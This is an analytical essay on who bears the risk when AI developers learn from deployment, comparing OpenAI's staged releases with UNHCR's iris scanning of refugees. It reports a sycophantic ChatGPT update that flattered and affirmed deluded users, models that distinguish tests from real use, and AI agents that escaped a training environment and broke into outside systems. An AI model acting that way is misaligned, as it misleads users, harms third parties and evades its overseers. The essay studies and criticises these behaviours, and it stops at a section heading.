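# Who bears the risk when AI systems are improved by learning from deployment

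## What learning from deployment means, and why refugee biometrics is a test of it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing an AI system in stages, watching what happens when people use it, and using those observations to correct the system and prepare the next release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treats it as one of its main safety strategies, reasoning that real use reveals failures that tests miss. These tests are called pre-deployment evaluation, which covers any check a developer makes before the intended users get the system, such as giving it sets of difficult questions or asking experts to attack it.

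A failure discovered in real use has usually already affected someone. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts, and began withdrawing it three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). In the autumn of 2002 UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, began testing an iris scanner on Afghan refugees returning home from Pakistan, to catch people who claimed travel assistance twice (UNHCR, *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology*, 2002). Both organisations learned from these deployments, but OpenAI gave no count of the users its update had hurt, and UNHCR's announcements gave no count of the refugees the scanner had wrongly refused. It is therefore fair to ask who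 bore the risk while the organisations learned, whether those people benefited, and whether anyone had asked them.

### How AI developers came to release in steps

The practice grew out of OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text). The company published a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It explained this in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and in May added a plan for what it called staged release, in which it would publish a family of models, smaller ones first, and give outsiders time after each release to examine the model and debate the consequences. OpenAI published the full model as the last stage later that year, although larger language models had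 come out in the meantime.

From June 2020, OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3 through an API, an interface that passes text to a model running on the company's own machines. This changed how the company could learn from deployment, because an API lets it see what customers do, limit how much they do and cut them off. Anyone who downloads a model can run it unobserved, which leaves its developer much less to learn from. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes small private trials, reviews of what customers were building, and limits on usage. It also reports that OpenAI had capped the length of generated text because it expected people to use GPT-3 for long disinformation articles. A pilot then showed that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and the staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

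OpenAI took the same approach with the general public when it released ChatGPT, and it was open about using them as a source of information. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described the free "research preview" as the latest step in its iterative deployment and asked users to report bad outputs, especially problems it did not yet know about. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

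OpenAI's fullest statement of the strategy is *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) to arrive in a single jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with each one the best place to learn how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The post attributes the caution over GPT-2 to the older view. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes that reading, The Decoder reported. In April 2026 the chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that iterative deployment was among the most important things the company had worked out, but added that it was not the only safety strategy.

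The emphasis has since shifted somewhat. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say who would check. They also wrote that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. That failure surfaced during training, so developers can evidently learn some lessons without a public release.

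Evaluation and deployment can overlap. OpenAI lists A/B tests among its checks before a launch. In these tests, a small share of real users get the new version, and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The company is still testing the new version, but it is already deployed to those users because they are relying on it.

### How biometric registration works

Biometric systems recognise people by measuring their bodies, most often the fingerprints, face or iris. Registration starts with enrolment. In UNHCR's Afghan operation, a camera photographed the refugee's iris, and software converted the image into a digital code, called a biometric template, for use in later comparisons. A server compared the new template with those collected at all of the agency's iris centres. If it found a match, staff refused the claim. Otherwise, they registered the refugee and cleared an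 aid package for collection in Afghanistan. UNHCR's *Iris testing of returning Afghans passes 200,000 mark* (2003) reported that the system had checked about 202,000 people in its first year and flagged about 1,000 of them as repeat claimants. At that stage, UNHCR stored the code without a name or any other personal detail.

The search just described is a one-to-many search, in which the software compares one person's template with every template in the database to find out whether that person is already there. A one-to-one check compares a new scan only with the record that the person claims as their own. In *The biometric assemblage*, the media scholar Madianou (2019) gives the example of the Zaatari camp in Jordan, where Syrian refugees pay for groceries by looking into a scanner at the till. She classes this as verification, the usual name for a one-to-one check.

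Two scans of the same eye never produce exactly the same code, so in either kind of comparison the software measures how far the codes differ and declares a match when the difference falls below a set threshold. A false match occurs when the software wrongly treats two people as the same person. A false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise that two scans come from one person. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, which is why Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US standards institute NIST, told GCN (2018) that a single percentage cannot express a system's accuracy.

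One-to-many search is much the harder task, and the arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance of a false match in one comparison. The chance of avoiding a false match in a single comparison is 1 − *p*, and in *N* independent comparisons it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. So the chance of at least one false match when searching a database of *N* people is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, the Cambridge computer scientist Daugman describes a system that errs once in a thousand comparisons, which would be a respectable rate for one-to-one checks. If the database holds 200 people, someone who is not in it has an 18% chance of matching somebody who is. With 2,000 people, the chance is 86%.

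Daugman, who designed the iris-matching algorithms he describes, argues that a large iris registry can largely avoid this problem by using a slightly stricter threshold. The threshold is the largest Hamming distance, or share of binary digits on which two codes disagree, that still counts as a match. Each reduction of 0.01 makes false matches nearly ten times rarer. The odds below come from his page *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*. The last column is a rough calculation from those odds, assuming about 20 billion comparisons, the number needed to compare each of 202,000 people with everyone enrolled earlier.

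| Threshold (Hamming distance) | Odds of a false match per comparison | Expected false matches among 202,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 in 4 million | about 5,100 |
| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million | about 780 |
| 0.31 | 1 in 185 million | about 110 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | about 14 |
| 0.29 | 1 in 13 billion | about 2 |

UNHCR announced in 2003 that the technology had "performed flawlessly", but gave neither a threshold nor an error rate. If Daugman's odds applied, the threshold cannot have been 0.33, because the scanners would have flagged far more than 1,000 people. At 0.32 most of the flags could have been mistakes, and at 0.30 hardly any could have been. Neither a refugee turned away because of a flag nor a reader of the announcement could tell which threshold was in use.

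Other biometrics lack this property of the iris, and errors are more common for some groups than others. In a student literature review, *Benefits and Risks of Using Biometric Technologies in Humanitarian Aid Efforts*, Sanz-Kimura (2022) notes that fingerprint readers are less accurate for manual labourers and the elderly, whose prints are fainter, and that iris scans are less accurate for people with impaired vision. For face recognition, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* models how differences between demographic groups in one-to-one checks carry over into one-to-many searches.

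Who suffers from an error depends on what the system is used for. When an agency searches for duplicate claims, a false match denies aid to someone entitled to it, while a false non-match means the agency gives out one extra package. When the system checks a shopper's identity at a supermarket till, a false non-match leaves the shopper without food. The choice of matching threshold therefore partly determines who is harmed by errors, and the people being scanned do not make that choice.

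### The parties, and four roles

Several organisations are involved in refugee biometrics. UNHCR registers refugees and holds the central database. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, distributes food and money, and in Jordan it releases payments after a check against UNHCR's records. Donors, mostly national governments, fund both agencies and want evidence that aid reached the right people. Madianou reports that the US government has encouraged biometrics for this reason. Vendors supply the technology. Iridian Technologies equipped the 2002 trial, and the consulting firm Accenture was UNHCR's partner in the global system that followed in 2015. Besides fees, companies can gain publicity, access to data and a chance to pilot new products.

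Two kinds of government also matter. The host government, which rules the state where the refugees now live, has jurisdiction over the aid agencies working there and may press them to share the data they collect. The country of origin, which the refugees fled, may have no part in the registration, but it can be the party they fear most. Sanz-Kimura cites Eritreans in Ethiopia and Rohingya in Bangladesh who worried that their biometric data would end up with the governments they had escaped.

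With this many parties, "learning from deployment" is too loose a phrase because it leaves out who is learning. It helps to separate four roles.

- **Who is exposed.** Exposure means being in a position where a system's failure, or its successful use by others, can harm you. The second half matters, because a perfectly correct match is dangerous in the hands of a hostile state. A risk-bearer is anyone in that position, including people who never used the system, such as the target of a fraud that somebody wrote with a chatbot.
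- **Who learns.** This is whoever receives the information that real use produces and is able to act on it.
- **Who gains.** Gains include revenue, savings, better service and greater safety. They may go to later users, or to people in another country.
- **Who decides.** Somebody chooses to start, to continue, to set the threshold and to stop.

A hobbyist who tries out an early version of her own program holds all four roles, so her case is no cause for concern. ChatGPT's users in April 2025 were exposed, but they also gained, since most of them presumably found the product useful and they received the corrected version. OpenAI learned and decided. On the Afghan border, the returning refugees were exposed, while UNHCR learned and decided. Donors gained if the scanner saved money, and honest claimants gained if more aid was left for them, but a refugee whom the system wrongly matched gained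 nothing.

### What the aid record can and cannot test

Aid agencies have been learning from deployment for longer than AI developers, and on a large scale. Madianou reports that UNHCR had recorded the biometrics of more than 7.1 million people in 60 countries by 2018. The work has gone on long enough for slow consequences to appear, such as a new use for old data or a government's request for a copy. It has also been examined from outside UNHCR, by the UN's internal auditors, who reviewed five of its country operations in 2016. By contrast, the detailed account of what OpenAI's tests showed before the April 2025 update comes from OpenAI itself.

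The evidence is slanted in different directions. UNHCR's early announcements promoted a programme it was proud of. Madianou is a critic, and her listed interviewees are mostly aid officials, donors, consultants and developers. Refugees' own accounts, which would matter most here, are the scarcest part of the record.

Some differences between the two cases make the aid record a harsh test, so a finding from it may overstate the risk to an ordinary ChatGPT user. Aid recipients have far fewer alternatives. As Madianou puts it, refusing to register means refusing aid, while someone who dislikes a chatbot can generally stop using it. The harm to aid recipients is also harder to undo. OpenAI restored the earlier version of its model in about a day, but an iris can't be replaced like a stolen password, and an agency that has given its data to a government can't control what later governments do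 with them.

In other respects, the comparison makes AI look safer than it is. A chatbot update reaches hundreds of millions of people within days, and misuse of the chatbot can hurt people who have never used it. Unlike an iris matcher, AI systems also gain new abilities from one release to the next. The aid record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about who bears the risk while an organisation learns, but very little about whether releasing AI in steps gives warning of a dangerous jump in capability.

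## The argument that releasing AI systems makes them safer

OpenAI has defended iterative deployment in several posts, but it has not set the argument out step by step. Written in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Developers cannot find some failures before release.
2. The failures of present systems are small and reversible enough to bear.
3. The developer will notice the failures and correct them.
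4. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.
5. Nothing that exposes fewer people would teach as much.
6. The people exposed are fairly placed, meaning that they agree to the risk, share in the gain or receive compensation.

If the first five premises hold, releasing AI systems is the best way to learn how to make them safe, but that doesn't show that a developer is entitled to release them. Someone could accept all five and still object that the lessons came from people who never agreed to provide them and got nothing in return. The argument needs the sixth premise to answer that objection.

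In its 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI asserts some of these premises and only implies others. It asserts most clearly that theory cannot predict every problem, so developers must try systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. It also asserts that it monitors models after release and learns from each system how to make the next one safe. It only implies that present risks are bearable, by warning that some future models may pose risks that outweigh their benefits. Its support for the fifth premise is weaker. Even if laboratory work is not enough, the general public may not need to take part, and OpenAI itself lists narrower options for dangerous models, such as giving access only to trusted users or releasing tools the AI has made instead of the AI itself.

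The sixth premise is missing. OpenAI comes closest to stating it when it says that deployment puts "the benefits of AI into people's hands" and that societies will have to find democratic ways to decide on the trade-offs. But the people who benefit may not be the people who get hurt, and a later democratic decision would not help people already exposed to the risks.

### Failures that tests miss

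There is good evidence that testing before release misses problems. The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. In one study it cites, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The warm models scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable ones, so the scores did not reveal the difference. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring than it used to be.

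OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 also supports this argument. The company had built its detection systems around the misuse it expected, such as political disinformation and malware, but then caught people using the model to promote dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies.

Trials can miss some failures because they are rare. Suppose a system harms one user in 10,000. The chance that a trial with *n* people includes at least one such case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. A trial with 500 people has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and the developer would need about 30,000 people to raise that chance to 95%.

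Critics suspect that developers call a failure undiscoverable when they didn't look very hard for it. The psychologist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's policy an excuse to release products without properly isolating and checking them first, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The suspicion has some basis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, depends heavily on the testers' skill and often lacks rigour. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

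Still, the same authors cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on released models from seven companies, and it seems unlikely that all seven were merely careless. The premise seems true, but the number of failures left for users to find depends on how thoroughly the developer tested before release, so releasing a system does not justify testing it only briefly.

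### Whether the harm is small and reversible

The risk seems to have been bearable for GPT-2. When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. Holding the model back would have offered only limited protection, because by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it.

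A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that developers can therefore be much bolder with the first kind of release and still act responsibly. He is right that the software can be withdrawn, but withdrawing it does not return the money somebody lost to a scam or erase a fake intimate image from the internet.

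In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for its most dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserves this level for models that could open unprecedented paths to "severe harm". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reports that this term means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

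Failures on that scale are not small. OpenAI can reply that the important risk is the one that remains after safeguards are in place. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolating models during research, monitoring them closely when staff use them, and guarding against misuse at scale after release. The company has also held models back. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it scrapped one release that autumn. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the premise that present failures are bearable. The developer now has to show this for each model and its safeguards, rather than assume it about today's AI in general.

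Those safeguards have failed at least once, and the failure harmed other organisations. OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, got out of control and broke into several organisations, including government systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying The New York Times, says that in November 2026 Altman called these incidents learning experiences and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. Hugging Face, however, had not volunteered to help OpenAI learn. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links to its account of the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident in model evaluation, so a public release was apparently not the cause. Withholding a model from release therefore does not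 always protect the public.

### Whether the developer will notice and correct

OpenAI has a record of correcting failures. For example, it withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update within days. It also has commercial reasons to correct them, because making a model safer can make it more useful. Its customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company had trained to follow users' intentions as part of its safety research.

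That incentive is strongest when the person harmed is a paying customer who can see what went wrong. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that a user's interests and society's may diverge, giving the example of fully automated copywriting, which helps the copywriter's client but fills the internet with poor text. Bengio and colleagues say more generally that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread across many people, hard to trace or borne by outsiders. A developer also sees only its own side of events, so it may have a record of the conversation in which someone wrote a fraudulent email but no record of the person who received it.

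Slow harms are hard to notice even after people start using a system. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often test safety controls on short exchanges, while some of the worst effects build up over months of separate conversations. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy, and that its internal studies of social impact often left it with more questions than answers.

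The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require the company to evaluate its systems for any kind of risk, according to Coggins and colleagues. They compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and graded its wording by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands each safety measure. It made only three areas a priority for evaluation (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself), which left out risks such as overreliance on AI and unsafe use. The chief executive could reject the advice of the company's safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee that he helped to lead.

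This study examined a document, and hardly any voluntary policy could meet the standard of "demand". It shows that OpenAI could ignore a failure without breaking its own rules, but not that it does. OpenAI has since brought in outside researchers, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models. Still, AI developers mostly set their own limits, whereas in American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

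The premise is believable for failures that annoy customers and show up quickly, but much less so for harm to people who have no account with the company.

### Whether the lessons carry over

OpenAI bases this premise on its newer view that AGI will arrive gradually, in a "continuous world". In a "discontinuous world", where AGI arrives in a sudden jump, developers would learn little about it from today's systems. At best, they could practise for it by treating weak systems with more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI compares its release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected a jump saw the release as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

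Brundage, who was closely involved in releasing GPT-2, rejects OpenAI's account of that release as practice for a sudden jump to AGI. In public posts that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. His answer to how much of this rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly was "None of it."

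The documents from 2019 mostly support him. In its announcement, OpenAI justified its caution by the risk of misuse and did not mention a jump to AGI. The staged release also worked as intended. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model. The version with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 6.07 out of 10, the one with 774 million scored 6.72, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.91. The small increase at the last step made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI did describe GPT-2 as a test case for developers of future powerful models, so some of the caution was practice, but practising does not require expecting a jump to AGI.

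Brundage was concerned about the burden of proof. He argued that treating the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake based on an outdated theory makes anyone who urges caution now seem alarmist and requires them to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping". But if that caution was itself iterative deployment, then holding a model back is part of the method.

OpenAI also warns that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes small. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would be similar enough. Mowshowitz thinks several past models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, were plausibly jumps already. He is more worried that growing capability could cause safety methods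 to stop working just as it makes failures more dangerous.

This problem would remain even if progress were steady. Suppose an AI agent must complete 50 steps in a row without a mistake to break into a network. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. Gradual progress on each step would thus turn a nearly harmless agent into a serious threat. A developer that had only watched the earlier agent in use would have seen very few break-ins to learn from.

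Defenders of the premise have two decent answers. First, some lessons, such as how to spot abuse or quickly withdraw a bad update, are more about the organisation than the model, so they should still apply when the model changes. Second, holding models back can make the change at each release larger, because the public then gets several improvements at once. Trager's point could therefore support smaller and more frequent releases.

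Mowshowitz himself backs the strategy for current models, with proper precautions, provided that developers use it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI expects safety cases to be harder to make for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". That expectation is hard to reconcile with much confidence that each model will teach the company what it needs to know about the next.

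### Where Anthropic and Google DeepMind stand

The published policies of OpenAI's two main rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, concentrate on the conditions a model must meet before release. According to the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, as of late 2025 Anthropic sorted its models into AI Safety Levels and required stricter standards for deployment, security or both when a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, paired with early-warning tests. Both companies also use safety cases for some risks.

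OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly, so the three are closer in written policy than their public arguments suggest. All three policies deal mainly with catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues note that such frameworks focus less on harms like non-consensual intimate imagery. The policies place few limits on learning from users when the risks fall below the catastrophic thresholds.

The disagreement is sharper in public. Anthropic has called for slower AI development, and Altman pushed back in October 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI also still differ on regulation, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026).

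Bengio and colleagues treat the way a system is released as a safety measure, but take no side on whether deployment itself aids safety. A developer can keep more options open if something goes wrong by starting with a limited group of users or providing access through an online service. This supports releasing in steps over releasing all at once, but does not establish that releasing is safer than waiting.

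### Time to adapt, and a share in the benefits

OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives society time to adjust, since people can't prepare sensibly for a technology they have never used. But a release can also shorten that time. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a starting gun that set off a rush of users and investment into AI. Institutions adapt slowly in any case. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years.

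The other reason is that people benefit from using AI, and delaying release denies them those benefits. A person who would have got useful medical information from a chatbot is worse off if the company withholds the chatbot, even though nobody will record the loss. But the benefits are uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Fraudsters can use AI against people in places where few have gained anything from it.

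### The total gain and the people who pay for it

According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman told Politico that the world should accept some bad things happening in exchange for AI's benefits and broad public access to it. His examples included misuse, scams and hacks.

An example with invented figures shows why this position is attractive. A developer releases a system to one million early users, discovers a failure that harms one user in 10,000, and finds a fix that halves that rate for the next 100 million.

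| Group | Users | Rate of harm | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early users | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Later users, without the fix | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Later users, with the fix | 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 |

The fix prevents 5,000 harms, or 50 for every early user harmed, so on these numbers the early release clearly reduces total harm. Even a fix that cut the rate by only 1% would have prevented as many harms as the early release caused.

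But the 5,000 count as a gain only if the later users would otherwise have received the unfixed system. If the alternative was no release, releasing the system harmed 5,100 people, and the product's benefits have to justify that harm. If a smaller trial would have revealed the same failure, some of the 100 were harmed unnecessarily.

The total also does not show who the 100 are. They might be a random selection of the early users, most of whom later benefit from the safer version. They might all belong to a group of 1,000 especially vulnerable users, whose risk was then 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 10,000. Or they might be victims of fraud who have never used the system. The table would be the same in all three cases, except for its label for the people harmed.

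The best defence of counting total harm is that every policy harms somebody. If the product will be released anyway, refusing the early release spares 100 people but harms 5,000 others, who matter just as much even though nobody can identify them yet. Suppose each of the 101 million users had to choose a policy without knowing which group they would be in. Learning early gives them about a 1 in 20,000 chance of harm, and not learning gives them 1 in 10,000, so everyone has reason to choose learning early. Burdens may also even out over time, because the early users of one release benefit from lessons learned when the last one harmed others. Professional risk managers reason similarly. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if it comes with an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere.

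The fairness objection is that this imagined choice settles the matter only when people face similar odds. The 1,000 vulnerable users don't, and a developer that studies its users may be able to identify them in advance. The fraud victims were never going to use the product, so its benefits to users don't make up for their losses. Adding up harms across different people treats them as a single person accepting a small harm now for a larger benefit later, but the people harmed here are not the ones who benefit. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

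Defenders can answer that nobody could obtain consent from everyone a chatbot might affect, and that requiring it would give each of those people a veto over something that helps millions. That is a strong argument against requiring universal consent, but not against compensation. Someone who objects on grounds of fairness can accept every figure in the table, agree that the early release was worth it, and still ask the developer to find the 100 people and compensate them for their losses. A larger net benefit would also leave more to compensate them with.

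## Whose use revealed the failures of ChatGPT

To compensate the people its releases had harmed, a developer would first have to identify them. This is partly possible with ChatGPT, because OpenAI has published figures on users in distress and outside researchers have read some of the conversations that went wrong. OpenAI spent much of 2025 correcting two related failures. The first was an April update that made ChatGPT flatter users in general. The second, which lasted longer and seems to have done more damage, was that ChatGPT agreed with people who were losing touch with reality.

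### How many people it takes to see a rare failure

The trial of about 30,000 people needed to catch a harm of 1 in 10,000 is one case of a general rule. If *p* is each user's risk, a developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case among *n* users when (1 − *p*)^*n* falls to 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is about −3, and the bottom is about −*p* when *p* is small, so

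*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Detecting a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people therefore takes about 300,000 users. Doctors use the same rule in reverse. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) reminded surgeons that after *n* operations without a particular disaster, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Likewise, if no one has a psychotic episode in a chatbot trial of 100,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 15,000 of 500 million weekly users would have one.

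A developer needs more users than the rule suggests, for two reasons. First, the rule counts all the cases that occur, but the developer learns only from the ones it notices. If it notices one case in 100, it needs 30 million users instead of 300,000, and about 300 people will have been harmed by then. Second, many harms also happen without any chatbot. Suppose 10 people in 100,000 have a mental health crisis in a given month anyway, and a new model adds one more. The developer would have to follow about 4 million people before the extra cases amounted to twice the random variation in the count, and it would need to know the normal rate precisely.

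Wide exposure therefore helps to find rare failures, but only up to a point. If a failure harms a fraction *p* of users, a release to 3/*p* users is expected to harm three people, however small *p* is. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 300,000 users are needed to find the failure. A release to 500 million people harms about 5,000, though 0.06% of those users would have been enough to find it. Exposing the rest does little to help find the failure unless cases are hard to notice.

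### How conversations become corrections

OpenAI first trains a model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's account of the April update, the score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

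Users supply some of this information deliberately, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and more without meaning to. In an A/B test, OpenAI also looks at how much people use each version and which of two answers they prefer. It draws on real conversations too, and *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets out five steps for turning them into corrections. The company defines a kind of harm, measures how often it occurs, checks its definitions with outside experts, retrains the model or changes the product, and measures again. For its mental health work, more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated ChatGPT's replies or gave other advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it uses to train and test the model.

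Users can influence later models even when the developer doesn't ask for their opinion. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, studied a loop in which people publish the AI answers they like, and the developer collects these from the web to train the next model. (They use "iterative deployment" for this loop alone.) They proved that the process is equivalent to a simple form of reinforcement learning called REINFORCE, which adjusts the model in the direction

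Σ *R*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, ∇ marks the change in the model's settings that would raise that probability fastest, and *R*(*y*) is the reward. If *R* is 1 for answers people keep and 0 for those they discard, the discarded answers drop out of the sum, leaving ordinary training on the kept answers. Training on kept answers therefore uses people's choices as a reward, even though nobody wrote one down.

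Corrêa and colleagues ran the loop on a small open model with 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle. In place of users, a program kept only the correct solutions. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many block-stacking tasks as before and five times as many Mars rover tasks. They warn that a hidden reward of this kind could work against safety training, but they did not test that. Users' approval is a less reliable signal than a program's check that a plan works, because users can be wrong about whether an answer they like was good for them.

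### The update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake while preparing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, when it added an explicit reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also changed how the chatbot used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it newer data. Each change looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

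*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested a candidate version of ChatGPT known internally as HH. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. HH generally did well in automated tests, and in an A/B test users preferred it and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had tried HH by hand and thought it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to follow the users' preference despite the team's concerns.

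The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT's absurd praise. One mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea and was told it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback.

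The rollback returned hundreds of millions of people to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, though less blatantly, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries found. OpenAI restored it because the company did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, explain each update's known limitations and, in some cases, let people opt in to try a new version first. In its first statement, OpenAI had also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

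The complaints that exposed HH came from people who found its flattery ridiculous, whereas the people it endangered tended to believe it. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. These emails were early reports of the more serious failure, but their senders were delighted with ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

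OpenAI could have discovered some of these failures without ChatGPT's users. In 2020, its models already powered Replika, an app for creating artificial friends, and many of the app's customers fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests showed that this danger was worth watching for, although they could not have shown how many people would be affected or how a conversation of several weeks would develop. If the company had watched for it, fewer people would have been harmed before it noticed.

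### Why approval hid the harm

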